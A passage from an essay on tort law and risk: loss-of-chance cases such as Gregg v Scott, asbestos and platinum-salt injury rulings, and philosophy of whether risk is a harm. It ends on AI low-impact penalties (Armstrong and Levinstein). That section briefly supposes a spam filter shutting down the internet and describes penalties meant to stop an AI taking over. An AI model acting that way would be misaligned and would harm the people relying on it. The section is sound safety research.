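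Few courts have fully applied the first of these conclusions. Marshall left open whether a patient can recover damages before the ultimate harm occurs. Indiana's highest court had allowed it in 2000, for a woman whose lung cancer was in remission. King argued in 1998 that patients should wait for the harm, and that courts or legislatures should extend the time limits for suing so that they would not lose their claims by waiting. But if a survivor cannot collect, it is hard to see the chance as something she owned, and it looks more like the probability that the doctor caused a death. Philosophers disagree about whether a chance has value apart from its outcome.

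### A living claimant: Gregg v Scott

In November 1994 Dr Scott told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his left arm was a harmless collection of fat. It was a lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and the mistake delayed treatment by nine months, during which the tumor spread into his chest. Gregg had high-dose chemotherapy, relapsed in 1998 and learned that his doctors did not expect to cure him. The medical experts defined a cure as ten years free of disease. They estimated that 42 of 100 patients with his type of cancer would be cured, and that by the trial in 2001 his own chance was about 25%.

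The trial judge dismissed the claim because Gregg would probably not have been cured anyway. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, also ruled against him, by three votes to two.

Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it irrational to compensate a patient for losing a 55% prospect of recovery but not for losing a 45% one. A doctor has a duty to improve the patient's prospects, and that duty would be empty for patients with poor prospects if they had no remedy when a doctor breached it. English courts already awarded damages for other lost chances. In 1911 a woman won damages for being wrongly denied the chance to compete in the final stage of a beauty contest. A client can also recover damages from a solicitor who misses the deadline for a lawsuit, even if the lawsuit would probably have failed. Nicholls thought that if the law protected a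 chance of financial gain, it should also protect a chance of survival.

Lord Hope, the other dissenter, also relied on the growth of the tumor, which he considered a physical injury caused by the delay. Courts routinely increase damages for an injury to cover the risk of later complications, as the Connecticut judges did for Petriello's risk of a bowel obstruction. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, replied that Gregg still had to show that the spread had shortened his life, and the trial judge had found that he would probably have died early anyway.

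Hoffmann also objected more generally that the law assumes everything has a determinate cause, even if nobody knows what it is. On that view, prompt treatment would either have cured Gregg or not, and courts deal with ignorance about which through the burden of proof. But this assumption isn't enough to defeat Gregg's claim. If Gregg's fate was fixed, so is the fate of someone with a head injury who may develop epilepsy, yet English courts compensate that person in proportion to the risk. Hoffmann distinguished such cases because nobody doubts that the head injury would be the cause of any epilepsy. His distinction between doubt about the cause and doubt about the amount of damages doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic.

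Baroness Hale was attracted to Hope's argument for a long time but rejected it, mainly because she worried that the new rule could not operate alongside the old one. Suppose a lost leg is worth £100,000. Under the old rule, a patient who had a 90% chance of keeping it recovers the whole sum, and a patient who had a 20% chance recovers nothing. If they could claim for the lost chance, they would recover £90,000 and £20,000. If claimants could pick whichever rule suited them, Hale wrote, the result would be "heads you lose everything, tails I win something".

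Massachusetts law shows that her worry was sound. Under the state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, jurors consider the lost chance only if they have decided that the negligence did not cause the death. Suppose careless doctors destroy the entire chance of survival of 100 patients who had a 60% chance and another 100 who had a 40% chance. All 200 die, and the negligence has caused 60 deaths in the first group and 40 in the second. Under the ordinary rule, the doctors pay in full for all 100 deaths in the first group and nothing for the second, so the total matches the 100 deaths they caused. In Massachusetts they would also pay 40% of the loss for each death in the second group, which brings the total to the equivalent of 140 deaths. King's proposal, which discounts damages in both groups, brings the total back to 100, but each family in the first group recovers only 60% of its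 loss.

The balance under the ordinary rule is partly luck, because it requires as many patients above the 50 percent line as below it. A specialist in late-stage cancers may treat hardly anyone above it.

Lord Phillips, the third judge in the majority, concluded that the lawyers and the appeal judges had misread the medical evidence. The 42% was the figure for a model group of patients, while the 25% was Gregg's own chance at the time of the trial, after two apparent relapses and five years of survival. No witness had testified that the delay accounted for the difference. Asked directly about the delay, Gregg's expert had estimated that it cut his chance from about 30% to about 10%. By the time the House of Lords heard the case, Gregg had gone three more years without a relapse, and Phillips thought he was probably cured and that the delay had only made the cure more painful.

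An award based on the trial judge's figures would have given Gregg 20% of the damages for a shortened life, though his life now seemed unlikely to be cut short. Phillips therefore thought the case a bad one for introducing the doctrine. He left open the possibility of a proportional award where the bad outcome has already happened, as it had in *Matsuyama*.

Gregg received nothing, partly because of how his lawyers had framed the claim. Phillips and Hale thought he could have sued for any extra suffering the delay had caused. Hale added that the delay might have reduced his median life expectancy, the age by which half of such patients would have died. Those lost years could count as a probable loss under the ordinary rule, even if the patient's chance of a cure was never above 50%.

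### Why courts keep the doctrine out of exposure cases

Gregg was in a similar position to the pipefitter Buckley, because nobody knew whether the harm he feared would come. But Gregg was already ill, and the judges on both sides relied on that. Nicholls limited his proposal to patients whose doctor had a duty to treat the illness at issue, and said it would not help people at risk from noxious substances. Hope said that a claim for a disease a person does not yet have is speculative. Hale feared that a broad version of the rule would let people exposed to asbestos or cigarette smoke sue before they had suffered any harm.

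Marshall likewise confined her ruling to medical malpractice. In 1996 the Oklahoma Supreme Court, which had accepted the doctrine for patients, refused to extend it to a telephone company in the case of a man who died of a heart attack after his wife could not get through to the emergency number.

The arithmetic does not justify the limit. King's formula gives the woman with the contaminated well the same $10,000 as payment at exposure. If she waits until she is ill, the formula as corrected for dead patients gives her one third of her loss, the same share as Rosenberg's proportional payment. This parallel is an inference from the formulas, and neither Marshall nor King's critics in *Gregg* drew it.

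One of Marshall's four reasons for the limit was that good statistics are more likely to exist for patients, since doctors record survival by stage. Such statistics do exist for common cancers, but they are no more specific to the individual than the asbestos studies are, and *Gregg* shows how badly lawyers can misuse them. There are better figures for asbestos workers and smokers than for a man with a rare lymphoma, though there were none for the residents of Legler. Marshall's point about statistics is a reason to demand good evidence in every case, whoever the defendant is.

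A stronger reason is that a patient goes to a doctor to improve her odds and the doctor agrees to try, while a landfill operator has made no such agreement with its neighbors. But the operator does have a duty not to make their odds worse, and an employer's duty to control asbestos dust exists only because the dust raises the chance of disease. If the purpose of a duty decides what counts as a loss, Buckley's employer caused him a loss by raising his chance of disease.

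Marshall's remaining reasons apply at least as well to exposure. She noted that patients often start with less than an even chance of survival, so the ordinary rule often denies them compensation. It does so even more often to exposed people, because an exposure rarely adds close to 50% to a person's risk. She also thought it wrong to leave the loss with the party less able to prevent it, and a family drawing water from a well is even less able to prevent it than a patient is.

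Medical cases differ from toxic exposure cases in numbers and timing. A negligent doctor has usually harmed one patient, and there are one or two possible defendants. A polluter may have exposed 10,000 people, some of whom also breathed solvents at work. In most medical cases, the patient has already died or lost the leg by the time of trial. These differences justify refusing to apply King's formula to people who are still healthy, but they give little support to refusing a proportional award to the 300 people near the landfill who do develop cancer, since their position resembles that of Matsuyama's family.

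### Liability for risk once the disease has come

English judges have made one large exception for industrial disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos while working for several employers and then developed mesothelioma. The medical evidence suggested that a single fiber might have started the cancer, and nobody could tell whose fiber it was. Each employer could therefore argue that one of the others was probably responsible, and under the ordinary rule none would have been liable. The House of Lords held that a claimant need only show that an employer had materially increased the risk. Under that rule, an employer responsible for a fifth of the exposure was liable for the whole disease.

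The House of Lords returned to the problem in *Barker v Corus* (2006), which combined three appeals. According to BIICL, a British institute for comparative law, one of the dead men had breathed asbestos in two jobs and while self-employed. In the other two cases only some of the employers were still solvent, and the lower courts had made those employers pay all the damages. A majority of the Lords held that each employer was liable only in proportion to the risk it had created. If a family's loss was £200,000, an employer responsible for a fifth of the exposure would pay £40,000.

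Fifteen months after refusing to treat Gregg's lost chance as damage, Hoffmann reasoned that the damage in these cases was the risk. But he allowed a claim only after the disease had developed. A healthy worker with the same exposure, and so the same increase in risk, could recover nothing. As in the case of a patient who survives, this limit suggests that the risk was a substitute for proof of what caused the disease.

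*Barker* left families to trace every employer and to bear the share of any that had gone bankrupt. Parliament reversed it for mesothelioma within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, any employer responsible for part of the risk owes the full damages and may then seek contributions from the others. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court upheld full damages for the family of an office worker even though her exposure at a factory had raised her risk by only 18% above the level from ordinary air. Her relative risk was 1.18, so the probability that the factory exposure caused her disease was about 15%, far below the one third at which the claim of the woman with the well fails.

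The Act does not cover other diseases, so *Barker* still applies to some of them. In 2016 the Court of Appeal applied it in a lung cancer case and limited six employers' liability to their combined share of the dead man's asbestos exposure, about 35%.

### The doctrine's present reach

By Marshall's count in 2008, the highest courts of at least twenty states and the District of Columbia had accepted loss of chance, and those of ten states had refused it. The list of supporters combines both versions of the doctrine, so it includes New Jersey for the relaxed test of causation in *Evers*. It also includes South Dakota, although the legislature there had already abolished the doctrine. Michigan's legislature had done much the same by requiring the lost opportunity to be greater than 50%.

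Courts remain divided. Minnesota reversed its position and accepted the doctrine in 2013, in the case of a living child whose doctor had allegedly missed her cancer. Oregon accepted it in 2017 for a stroke patient who had lost a one-in-three chance of a good recovery, although its wrongful death statute still excludes such claims. Nebraska rejected the doctrine that year, and North Carolina rejected it in 2020 for a stroke patient with a 40% chance of a better result. *Gregg* remains the law in England.

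The American Law Institute's 2005 draft took no position on lost chance and left the question to future *Restatements*. In May 2024 its members approved a volume on medical malpractice, and one of the volume's fifteen sections is titled "Lost Chance". It covers what distinguishes medical liability from the rest of tort law and leaves general doctrines to other volumes, including the one that contains the rule on medical monitoring.

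## Bodily change without symptoms, and whether risk is itself a harm: Rothwell and Dryden

The smokers in *Donovan* could ask for chest scans only because their experts had described changes in their cells. English judges have twice decided whether a change in the body that a worker cannot feel is an injury. Asbestos workers lost in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), but workers who had handled platinum salts won in *Dryden v Johnson Matthey* (2018) because the change had left them unable to do their jobs.

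### Scars that do no harm

Pleural plaques are patches of scar tissue on the pleura, the membrane that covers the lungs. They form in some people who have breathed asbestos, and doctors rarely detect them in the first twenty years after exposure. Plaques hardly ever cause symptoms and do not turn into any other disease. But they are a sign of heavy exposure, and the fibers that remain in the lungs can cause asbestosis, lung cancer or mesothelioma. Fordham (2008), in *Risk and Anxiety*, reports that men with the claimants' level of exposure had a 5% chance of developing one of the life-threatening diseases.

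In the 1980s three English trial judges awarded damages to men with plaques, each for a different reason. One thought a change in the pleura was a sufficient injury. Another disagreed, but thought the plaques were sufficient when combined with the risk of disease and the man's anxiety. The third relied on the damage that fibers cause as they pass through the lungs. For about the next twenty years, employers' insurers settled such claims, typically for several thousand pounds.

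In 2005 a group of insurers fought ten test cases. The trial judge allowed the claims, but the Court of Appeal reversed him by two votes to one. Four of the workers appealed to the House of Lords, where all five judges ruled against them.

### Why plaques, risk and anxiety failed

Lord Hoffmann defined damage as being worse off, physically or economically, and asked whether a man was appreciably worse off for having plaques. He compared the claimants with the steel dressers in *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963), whose lungs had been scarred by silica dust. They too felt nothing in ordinary life, but the scars reduced their lung capacity, made them more prone to bronchitis and tuberculosis, and shortened their lives. The House of Lords had therefore held that they were injured before they knew it, which defeated their claims because the time limit had already run out. Parliament changed the limitation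 rules the same year. Plaques have none of the scars' effects, so the judges in *Rothwell* held that plaques were either not an injury or too slight an injury to matter.

The dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith, had pointed out that a claimant would receive compensation for a similar lesion elsewhere on the body. But a scar on the face, unlike one on the pleura, is visible and changes how other people see the person who has it.

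The claim for added risk failed because the risk was not yet damage. Compensating the men for it would have given a windfall to those who stayed well and too little to those who became ill. American courts had raised the same objection to payment at exposure. Fordham concedes that courts face this difficulty whenever they compensate someone for a future illness, but they accept it only when the claimant already has an injury.

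The claims for anxiety failed because English law compensates psychiatric illness but not worry, however reasonable. In 1992 the House of Lords had refused damages for the terror that two sisters felt before they died in the crush at the Hillsborough football stadium. Fordham's reason for the rule is that worry ranges from an occasional bad thought to constant dread, and it is hard to imagine where a court could draw the line short of a medical diagnosis.

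The workers' main argument was that the plaques, the risk and the anxiety together made up an injury, even if none did separately. Lord Scott answered that "nought plus nought plus nought equals nought." According to the New Law Journal, the workers called this kind of reasoning a reductionist fallacy. They had a point, and Fordham makes a similar one. The law had valued each item at zero because it was too small or because nobody can sue for it alone. Three losses of £300, each too small to be worth a lawsuit, add up to £900, so the judges still had to decide whether items of that kind can be added.

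Lord Hope's answer was better. He thought that a plaque was harmless, so it added nothing to the sum, and that the plaques did not cause the risk. The fibers caused both the plaques and the risk, and the risk caused the fear. Suppose a sack of asbestos falls on a worker, breaks his toe and covers him in dust. He can sue for the broken toe and for any risk that it will become arthritic. On the Lords' reasoning, the broken toe does not entitle him to damages for the risk of mesothelioma, because it does not cause mesothelioma. Lord Rodger said that the plaques were only a "hook" on which to hang a claim for damages they had not caused.

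Sarah Green, an English law professor, added that paying for plaques would favor some workers over others who had breathed just as much dust. Fordham replies that a man whose doctor finds plaques learns, or is reminded, how much danger he is in, while a man without a diagnosis can go on hoping. That is a good reason to think the diagnosed man suffers more, but his extra suffering is anxiety, for which he cannot recover damages.

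One of the four, Mr Grieves, had become clinically depressed after he learned of his plaques. Courts do compensate people for depression, so he had the damage the others lacked. He lost because his employer could not have foreseen his depression. His job had ended more than thirty years before the plaques were discovered, and his own expert called his reaction "relatively unique".

Fordham was surprised that none of the judges mentioned *Barker*, in which Hoffmann had treated risk as the damage seventeen months earlier, though only for people who already had the disease. She finds *Rothwell* easier to defend than *Gregg*, because a doctor who destroys a patient's 42% chance of a cure may never pay anything, but an employer whose worker develops an asbestos disease will be liable for it. Her point about employers is mostly right for mesothelioma, because asbestos causes nearly all cases among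 such workers, and since 2014 a levy on insurers has funded payments to patients who cannot trace a former employer or its insurer. A worker with lung cancer, especially one who smoked, may still be unable to prove the cause.

Lord Scott said that someone who has inhaled the fibers must "simply wait and hope for the best", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In 2009 the Scottish Parliament passed a statute that makes symptomless plaques an injury, and insurers failed to overturn it in the UK Supreme Court. Northern Ireland later passed a similar law. In England the government only offered £5,000 to people who had started claims before the ruling, so a worker who develops plaques today can sue over them in Scotland but not in England.

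### The platinum workers

Johnson Matthey makes catalytic converters using platinum salts. It failed to clean its factories properly, and workers became sensitized, meaning their immune systems produced an antibody that reacts to the salts. Sensitization causes no symptoms, but a sensitized person who breathes the salts again will probably develop an allergy, with running eyes, skin irritation or asthma.

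The company regularly tested workers by pricking their skin with a weak solution of the salts. If a red lump appeared, it moved the worker out of areas where he might be exposed to them. One of the three claimants took another job at the company for what he said was much lower pay, and the company dismissed the other two.

The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both thought *Rothwell* decided the case. They saw the antibody as harmless in itself, like a plaque, because a worker who stays away from platinum salts will never become ill. The men had lost wages, but lost wages without an injury do not usually support a negligence claim. Lord Justice Sales regarded the men's removal from their jobs as a precaution against an injury that had not happened.

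The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts in *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018). Lady Black described platinum allergy as a process with two stages, sensitization and then symptoms. A skin test can catch sensitization in a new worker in time to get him away from platinum salts before symptoms develop. Once he is sensitized, he has lost that protection and his body is no longer fit for the work. Medical experts had told the court that plaques are different because further exposure to asbestos does not make them noticeably worse.

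The company's lawyer conceded that a person who became sensitive to sunlight would have an injury, because sunlight is part of everyday life, but argued that platinum salts are not. Lady Black answered that people's everyday lives vary, and that these men's had included working around platinum salts. She imagined a professional coffee taster who loses a little of his sense of taste. Most people would never notice such a change, but the taster would lose his livelihood, and she thought a court would readily call the loss of taste an injury.

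The company also argued that its agreement with the trade union, not the antibody, had kept the men from their jobs. Lady Black replied that the agreement was a response to the antibody, and that a sensitized worker would have to avoid the salts under any employer. A worker about to retire would be injured too, although his damages would be small. On this view he has lost something even if he would never have used it, which is close to option value, the worth of being able to do something later. Some designers of AI impact penalties also penalize lost options, although judges have not drawn that parallel.

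*Platinum Salts and the Symptomless Injury* (2018), by Keoghs, a firm that acts for insurers, found the reasoning hard to follow and warned of more claims over sensitization. The judgment does leave the boundary vague, because Lady Black followed *Cartledge* and treated whether a physical change has done material damage as a question of fact in each case.

### How far a lost ability separates the two cases

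The distinction in *Dryden* is sound as a comparison between an antibody and a plaque, because only the antibody stops a worker from safely doing something he could do before. One of the experts' reasons, that plaques do not close off any jobs since the law restricts exposure to asbestos anyway, is weaker. Health and safety rules also forbade the exposure to platinum salts, and Lady Black thought the company's reliance on those rules rang hollow.

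The distinction is less convincing if one compares an antibody with asbestos fibers in the lungs. The fibers create a risk, but they can also change what a person can safely do. An American study of insulation workers, published in 1979, found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of death from lung cancer by about five, smoking alone by about eleven, and the two together by about fifty. A man with fibers in his lungs can therefore no longer smoke at the ordinary risk, just as the platinum workers could no longer do their jobs at the ordinary risk. Few judges would award damages for the lost chance to smoke more safely, but they would refuse because smoking is dangerous and of little value, not because the man's body is unchanged.

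The two rulings together also have an odd result. A platinum worker who can remove almost all of his risk by changing jobs is compensated, while an asbestos worker who can do little to reduce his 5% risk of a fatal disease is not. The difference is that the platinum worker loses money by avoiding the danger, and a court can measure that loss by comparing his wages before and after. The asbestos worker has no such loss to show. Claimants seeking medical monitoring try to show one through the price of the tests, which is as definite as a lost wage.

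Hoffmann's definition of damage refers to a person's "health or capability". The decision in *Dryden* depended on capability. Whether the asbestos worker is worse off in health depends on whether someone with a 5% chance of a fatal disease is, for that reason alone, less healthy than someone without that risk. Philosophers have discussed the more general question of whether a risk that never leads to anything harms the person exposed to it.

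### The bullet and the sleeper

Suppose a man fires a rifle at night through a stranger's open bedroom window. The bullet passes a few inches above her head and out through another window into a field. She sleeps on, nobody ever tells her, and her life continues as it would have anyway. Suppose also that one such shot in twenty would kill the sleeper, the same 5% as in *Rothwell*.

On the usual definition, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, so the shot did not harm the sleeper. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, disagrees. She begins with similar cases, including a drunk surgeon and a pilot who has not slept, and distinguishes "outcome harm", such as a wound, from "risk harm", which is the exposure to risk itself. She argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, that this interest is part of their welfare,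 and that setting it back harms them. On her view, the man harmed the sleeper when he fired, even though he missed.

People usually want to avoid risks because they want to avoid what the risks lead to, so although the sleeper would have paid a great deal beforehand to prevent the shot, it is not clear that she had a separate interest in avoiding the risk. If she learned of the shot a year later, she might be badly shaken, but it is hard to see what else she would pay to undo. The woman with the contaminated well would pay a lot today to undo her exposure, because her risk has not ended. She will be in the sleeper's position only if she dies at ninety of something else. Finkelstein's argument is therefore more persuasive while the risk has not ended, which is when people sue over toxic exposure.

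Finkelstein's view also raises a problem of double payment, though this is an inference from her distinction, not something she says. In the earlier landfill example, paying 10,000 people $10,000 each for their added risk costs $100 million. If risk harm and outcome harm are separate losses, the 100 people whose cancer the landfill causes should also receive $1 million each, and the operator pays $200 million for cancers that cost $100 million. A court could avoid this by deducting the first payment from the second, but it would then be treating the payment for risk as an advance on the later loss, which is how her critics see it.

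The legal philosopher Stephen Perry is the best known of those critics. His *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) argues that not every setback to a person's interests is a harm. If he is right, Finkelstein needs a further argument to get from the sleeper's interest in safety to the conclusion that the shot harmed her. Perry's main objection, made in earlier work, concerned what a risk is, and it is strong in the sleeper's case. Given how the man held the rifle, the bullet was always going to miss, so the shot made nothing about her body or her future worse.

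John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, offers a different explanation of what is wrong with the shot. In articles from 2009 and 2012 and in his book *Imposing Risk* (2017), he argues that a risk takes away safe options and so limits a person's autonomy, whether or not it causes any other harm. He compares imposing a risk with laying a trap. If someone hides a trap on one of the paths across a park, a walker has fewer safe ways across, even if she takes another path and never hears of the trap.

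The sleeper is a hard case for Oberdiek. For the fraction of a second the bullet took to cross the room, she could not safely have sat up in bed, but she was asleep and could not have chosen to. He can reply that a person locked in a room loses the option to leave even if she sleeps until somebody unlocks the door. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the sleeper's loss very small, because it lasted only an instant. A shot that misses by inches seems much worse than locking a sleeping stranger's door for an hour. Lost options do not explain why, and the obvious explanation is that the shot might have killed her.

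Oberdiek's account works better for exposures that last. For six years the woman with the well lost the option of drinking safely from her own tap, although she did not know it. The platinum workers permanently lost the option of doing one kind of work. When the woman found out, she stopped drinking the water and could drink safely from another source, but she still had a risk that no choice of hers could remove. Oberdiek might say that she has lost every future without the added risk. That stretches the word "option", since she cannot choose whether to get cancer, and it makes his view hard to tell apart from Finkelstein's.

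Adriana Placani (2017) argues that a risk can both wrong and harm a person, at least when someone imposes it on her intentionally and without her consent. On this account the harm lies in the disrespect to the victim, so it does not depend on what she knows. By this argument, the man harmed the sleeper if he aimed at her, but there is no reason here to think he harmed her if he was a careless hunter a mile away. The argument fits the bullet better than it fits most toxic exposures, because the operator of a leaking landfill usually wants to save money and would be glad if nobody were exposed.

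Kritika Maheshwari (2021) rejects both Finkelstein's and Oberdiek's accounts. She argues that neither a person's preference for safety nor her autonomy shows that risk is a harm in itself. Risk can still do harm through its effects, such as distress, but only in a narrow range of cases. On her view, the shot did not harm the sleeper, who felt nothing, but it would have harmed her if a neighbor had told her about it the next morning and this had distressed her. Courts that allow medical monitoring reason similarly when they make a defendant pay for the tests but not for the risk, although this comparison is an inference.

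These writers mostly agree that the man did something wrong but disagree about whether the sleeper lost anything. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky explained in *Unrealized Torts* (2002) why tort law can separate these two questions. They see tort law as a way for victims to respond to people who have wronged them, and they think the wrong in negligence is carelessly injuring someone. A careless act that injures nobody is therefore an unfinished wrong. The state can prosecute the man for endangering the sleeper, as it can prosecute an attempted murder, but she has no injury to sue over.

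This fits the law of negligence well, but other torts do not require harm. If the sleeper owns the house, the bullet's passage through her bedroom was a trespass, and she could recover a token sum. In 1925 the Supreme Court of Montana upheld an award of one dollar against a man who had fired a shotgun over someone else's land. Tort law can therefore treat an act as a complete wrong when nobody is worse off, so Goldberg and Zipursky need to explain why negligence is different. One reason is that a trespass has a clear boundary, while a careless act may endanger thousands of people to different degrees.

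*Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (Scheuerman 2012) also concludes that risk alone is not a setback to an interest, and argues that it should not be grounds for a claim even if it were. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Ronen Perry 2023) challenges the requirement of harm itself. The sleeper shows the appeal of this position. If the man had fired an inch or two lower, he would have owed a fortune, and he owes nothing only because he was lucky. But a criminal court can punish him whether or not he hits anyone, and his luck is not a reason to pay the sleeper.

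### Probability and what the observer knows

A probability, such as the 5% in these examples, may describe only what somebody knows. If so, it is unclear how it could harm anyone else.

Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines that Beth pulls the trigger of a revolver she reasonably believes holds one bullet and five empty chambers. For Beth, the chance of a shot is one in six. But this number is her degree of belief, and Rowe argues that a belief cannot by itself interfere with the interests of the person she points the gun at. If the gun is empty, anyone who has looked inside knows that the victim was never in danger.

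Defining the probability as a frequency, the share of similar acts that end badly, would make it independent of Beth's beliefs. For the sleeper, this is the share of shots through bedroom windows that hit somebody. But that share depends on which shots count as similar. Among shots by good marksmen who aim at the wall above the bed, it is lower than 5%, and among shots with the same rifle at the same angle, it is zero. The shot through the sleeper's window belongs to all these groups, and nothing about her determines which one is right.

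Stephen Perry's objection to risk as harm relies on this. According to a student essay in Lex Loci (2013), Perry argues that in a universe where earlier events fix later ones, a person with full information could sort people at the moment of exposure into those who will fall ill and those who will not. The exposure sets back the health of the first group and does nothing to the second. Finkelstein replies, according to the essay, that this matters only if outcome harms are the only kind the law can compensate. Her reply shows that Perry has not refuted her, but it does not explain what risk harm consists of if a person with full information would no longer speak of risk.

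The contaminated well illustrates Perry's point. Suppose that all 100 extra cancers will occur among the 500 of the 10,000 neighbors who carry a particular gene. Before anyone discovers the gene, each neighbor has an added risk of 1%. Once a laboratory can test for it, 9,500 people have no added risk and the other 500 have an added risk of 20%. If the 1% risk was a harm, the test removed a harm from 9,500 people without changing their bodies. It is more natural to say that the water never harmed them and that nobody knew this before the test.

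Adler (2003) makes a similar criticism in *Risk, Death and Harm* and concludes from it that imposing a risk, in the sense of a frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm. He also objects to regulators using such frequencies to decide which hazards to control.

Some events, such as whether a radioactive atom decays in the next minute, may be matters of chance however much anyone knows. If a machine will fire at the sleeper when a certain atom decays, her risk is a fact about the machine and not a gap in someone's knowledge. Rowe thinks even this kind of risk is not a harm, and argues this with an example about a deadly game of bingo. His position is harder to defend here, because learning more would not remove the danger. But if the atom does not decay, she ends up exactly as well off as she would have been without the machine, so Finkelstein must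 still explain what she lost. This kind of chance may also matter in practice, since radiation damages DNA partly at random.

Courts can still use probabilities even though they depend on what is known. Doctors, insurers and the woman herself have to act on current knowledge. If she pays for a test because of the best current estimate of her risk, she has spent that money even if a later discovery shows that she was always safe. The objection also does not affect the main economic argument for proportional liability. Suppose each cancer causes a $1 million loss and the operator pays at exposure. If the gene has not yet been found, each of the 10,000 neighbors gets $10,000. If it has, each of the 500 carriers gets $200,000 and everyone else gets nothing. The operator pays $100 million in both cases. Someone who thinks that risk is never a harm can therefore still believe that a polluter should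 pay in proportion to the risk it created, because that makes it pay for the cancers it causes.

The philosopher David McCarthy has suggested more broadly that existing compensation practices may rest on a basic principle of liability for imposing risks. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend him against objections from Stephen Perry and the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. A promise to pay £200,000 if a 5% risk materializes is worth £10,000 on the day it is made, so a law that compensates only people who fall ill can be seen as charging for the risk afterwards. This interpretation of the ordinary rules works well, provided that the defendant can still pay and the claimant can prove the cause. The second condition matters a great deal, since none of the 300 cancer patients near the landfill could prove the cause.

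### The risks that everyone imposes

If risk is a harm, almost everyone harms other people every day. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, in a little over 3 trillion miles of driving, so a ten-mile trip to the shops has about a one in eight million chance of killing someone, including the driver. If a death is a loss of $10 million, the trip imposes an expected loss of $1.25. Spread over 500 people along the way, that is a quarter of a cent each, far less than the cost of sending any of them a check.

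Finkelstein can answer that a harm is not always a wrong. Negligence also requires a breach of duty, and a careful driver has not breached one, so the people he passes have no claim even if he has harmed them slightly. But a driver who reads a text message for five seconds on a busy street has breached his duty to everyone nearby, and if risk is a harm, each of them has a complete claim against him. In his example of the woman just ahead of a reckless driver, Justice Kavanaugh assumes that she has no claim.

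A minimum size for the risk would remove most of these claims. In the U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 case on workplace benzene limits, the leading opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from drinking chlorinated water was clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing gasoline vapor could well be. That leaves a wide range of possible thresholds, and a threshold could also exclude risks that kill many people. A factory that adds a one-in-a-million risk to each of 50 million people will kill about 50 of them, though no individual risk comes near the threshold.

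George Fletcher, an American legal scholar, took another approach in 1972. He proposed that an injured person should recover when the defendant had exposed her to a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she imposed on the defendant. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything merely for being on the road. But a pilot endangers people on the ground who pose no comparable risk to him. Hurd's *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003) examines this theory in detail.

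Fletcher was explaining when an injured person should be paid, so applying his test to people who have not been hurt extends it. The extended test gives sensible results in the main examples. The sleeper was not shooting at anybody, and the families near the landfill were not putting benzene in the operator's water. But reciprocity concerns fairness between people, and it cannot show whether risk is a harm. If two neighbors both dump solvents carelessly and contaminate each other's wells, the risks are reciprocal, but each neighbor is still more likely to get cancer than before.

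Oberdiek's view faces the same difficulty, because every car on a street makes it a little less safe to cross. He accepts that people may impose many risks on one another, and asks whether the person who imposes a risk can justify it to the person who bears it. A driver can usually do this, since the people he passes also benefit from being able to drive, ride in ambulances and have food delivered. The man with the rifle cannot justify the risk he imposes on the sleeper. This test depends on the reasons for an act as well as the size of the risk, much as the test for breach does when courts weigh the danger against the burden of precautions.

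## Penalizing shifts in probability: the low-impact proposal and the SafeLife benchmark

Driving to the shops slightly changes somebody's chance of dying, and almost everything an AI agent does changes the chance of something. Designers who want to penalize changes in probability therefore need a way to ignore most of them. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several ways to do this. They were worried about very powerful systems with simple goals, such as a spam filter that stops spam by shutting down the internet.

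### The world with the AI and the world without it

Like the shopping robot, their AI maximizes a task score minus a weighted penalty, $U = u - \mu R$. The baseline is the probability distribution over future worlds if the AI is never turned on. The penalty depends on how much the distribution with the AI running differs from that baseline.

To calculate this, a running AI has to assign probabilities to a world in which it is off. Armstrong and Levinstein would send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write $X$ for the signal getting through and $\neg X$ for the signal failing. Since either can happen, the AI can estimate the chance of any event given $X$ and given $\neg X$. But engineers who found the machine off would probably try again, so the baseline would soon contain a running AI. Armstrong and Levinstein think other techniques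 could deal with this problem.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a baseline in which the AI comes on and does nothing. This differs slightly from a baseline in which the AI never comes on, because people may react to the presence of a machine. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore keep the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running and only its decisions can make the two distributions differ.

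Atom by atom, every world with the AI differs from every world without it. To get around this, Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by a long list of variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values on the whole list count as the same world, a step they call coarse-graining. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the penalty is the largest difference in probability that the AI makes to any such list:

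$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Suppose the list has a single entry, whether the Shanghai index closes up, flat or down. If the probabilities are 50%, 10% and 40% without the AI and 53%, 10% and 37% with it, then $R$ is 0.03.

The penalty can work with variables nobody cares about, such as Io's rotation. With millions or billions of variables, an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them, and the penalty is meant to stop it before it is powerful enough to set them all as it likes. The designers have to leave out variables tied directly to the AI. Its own electricity consumption would reveal its presence, though the whole county's consumption might not.

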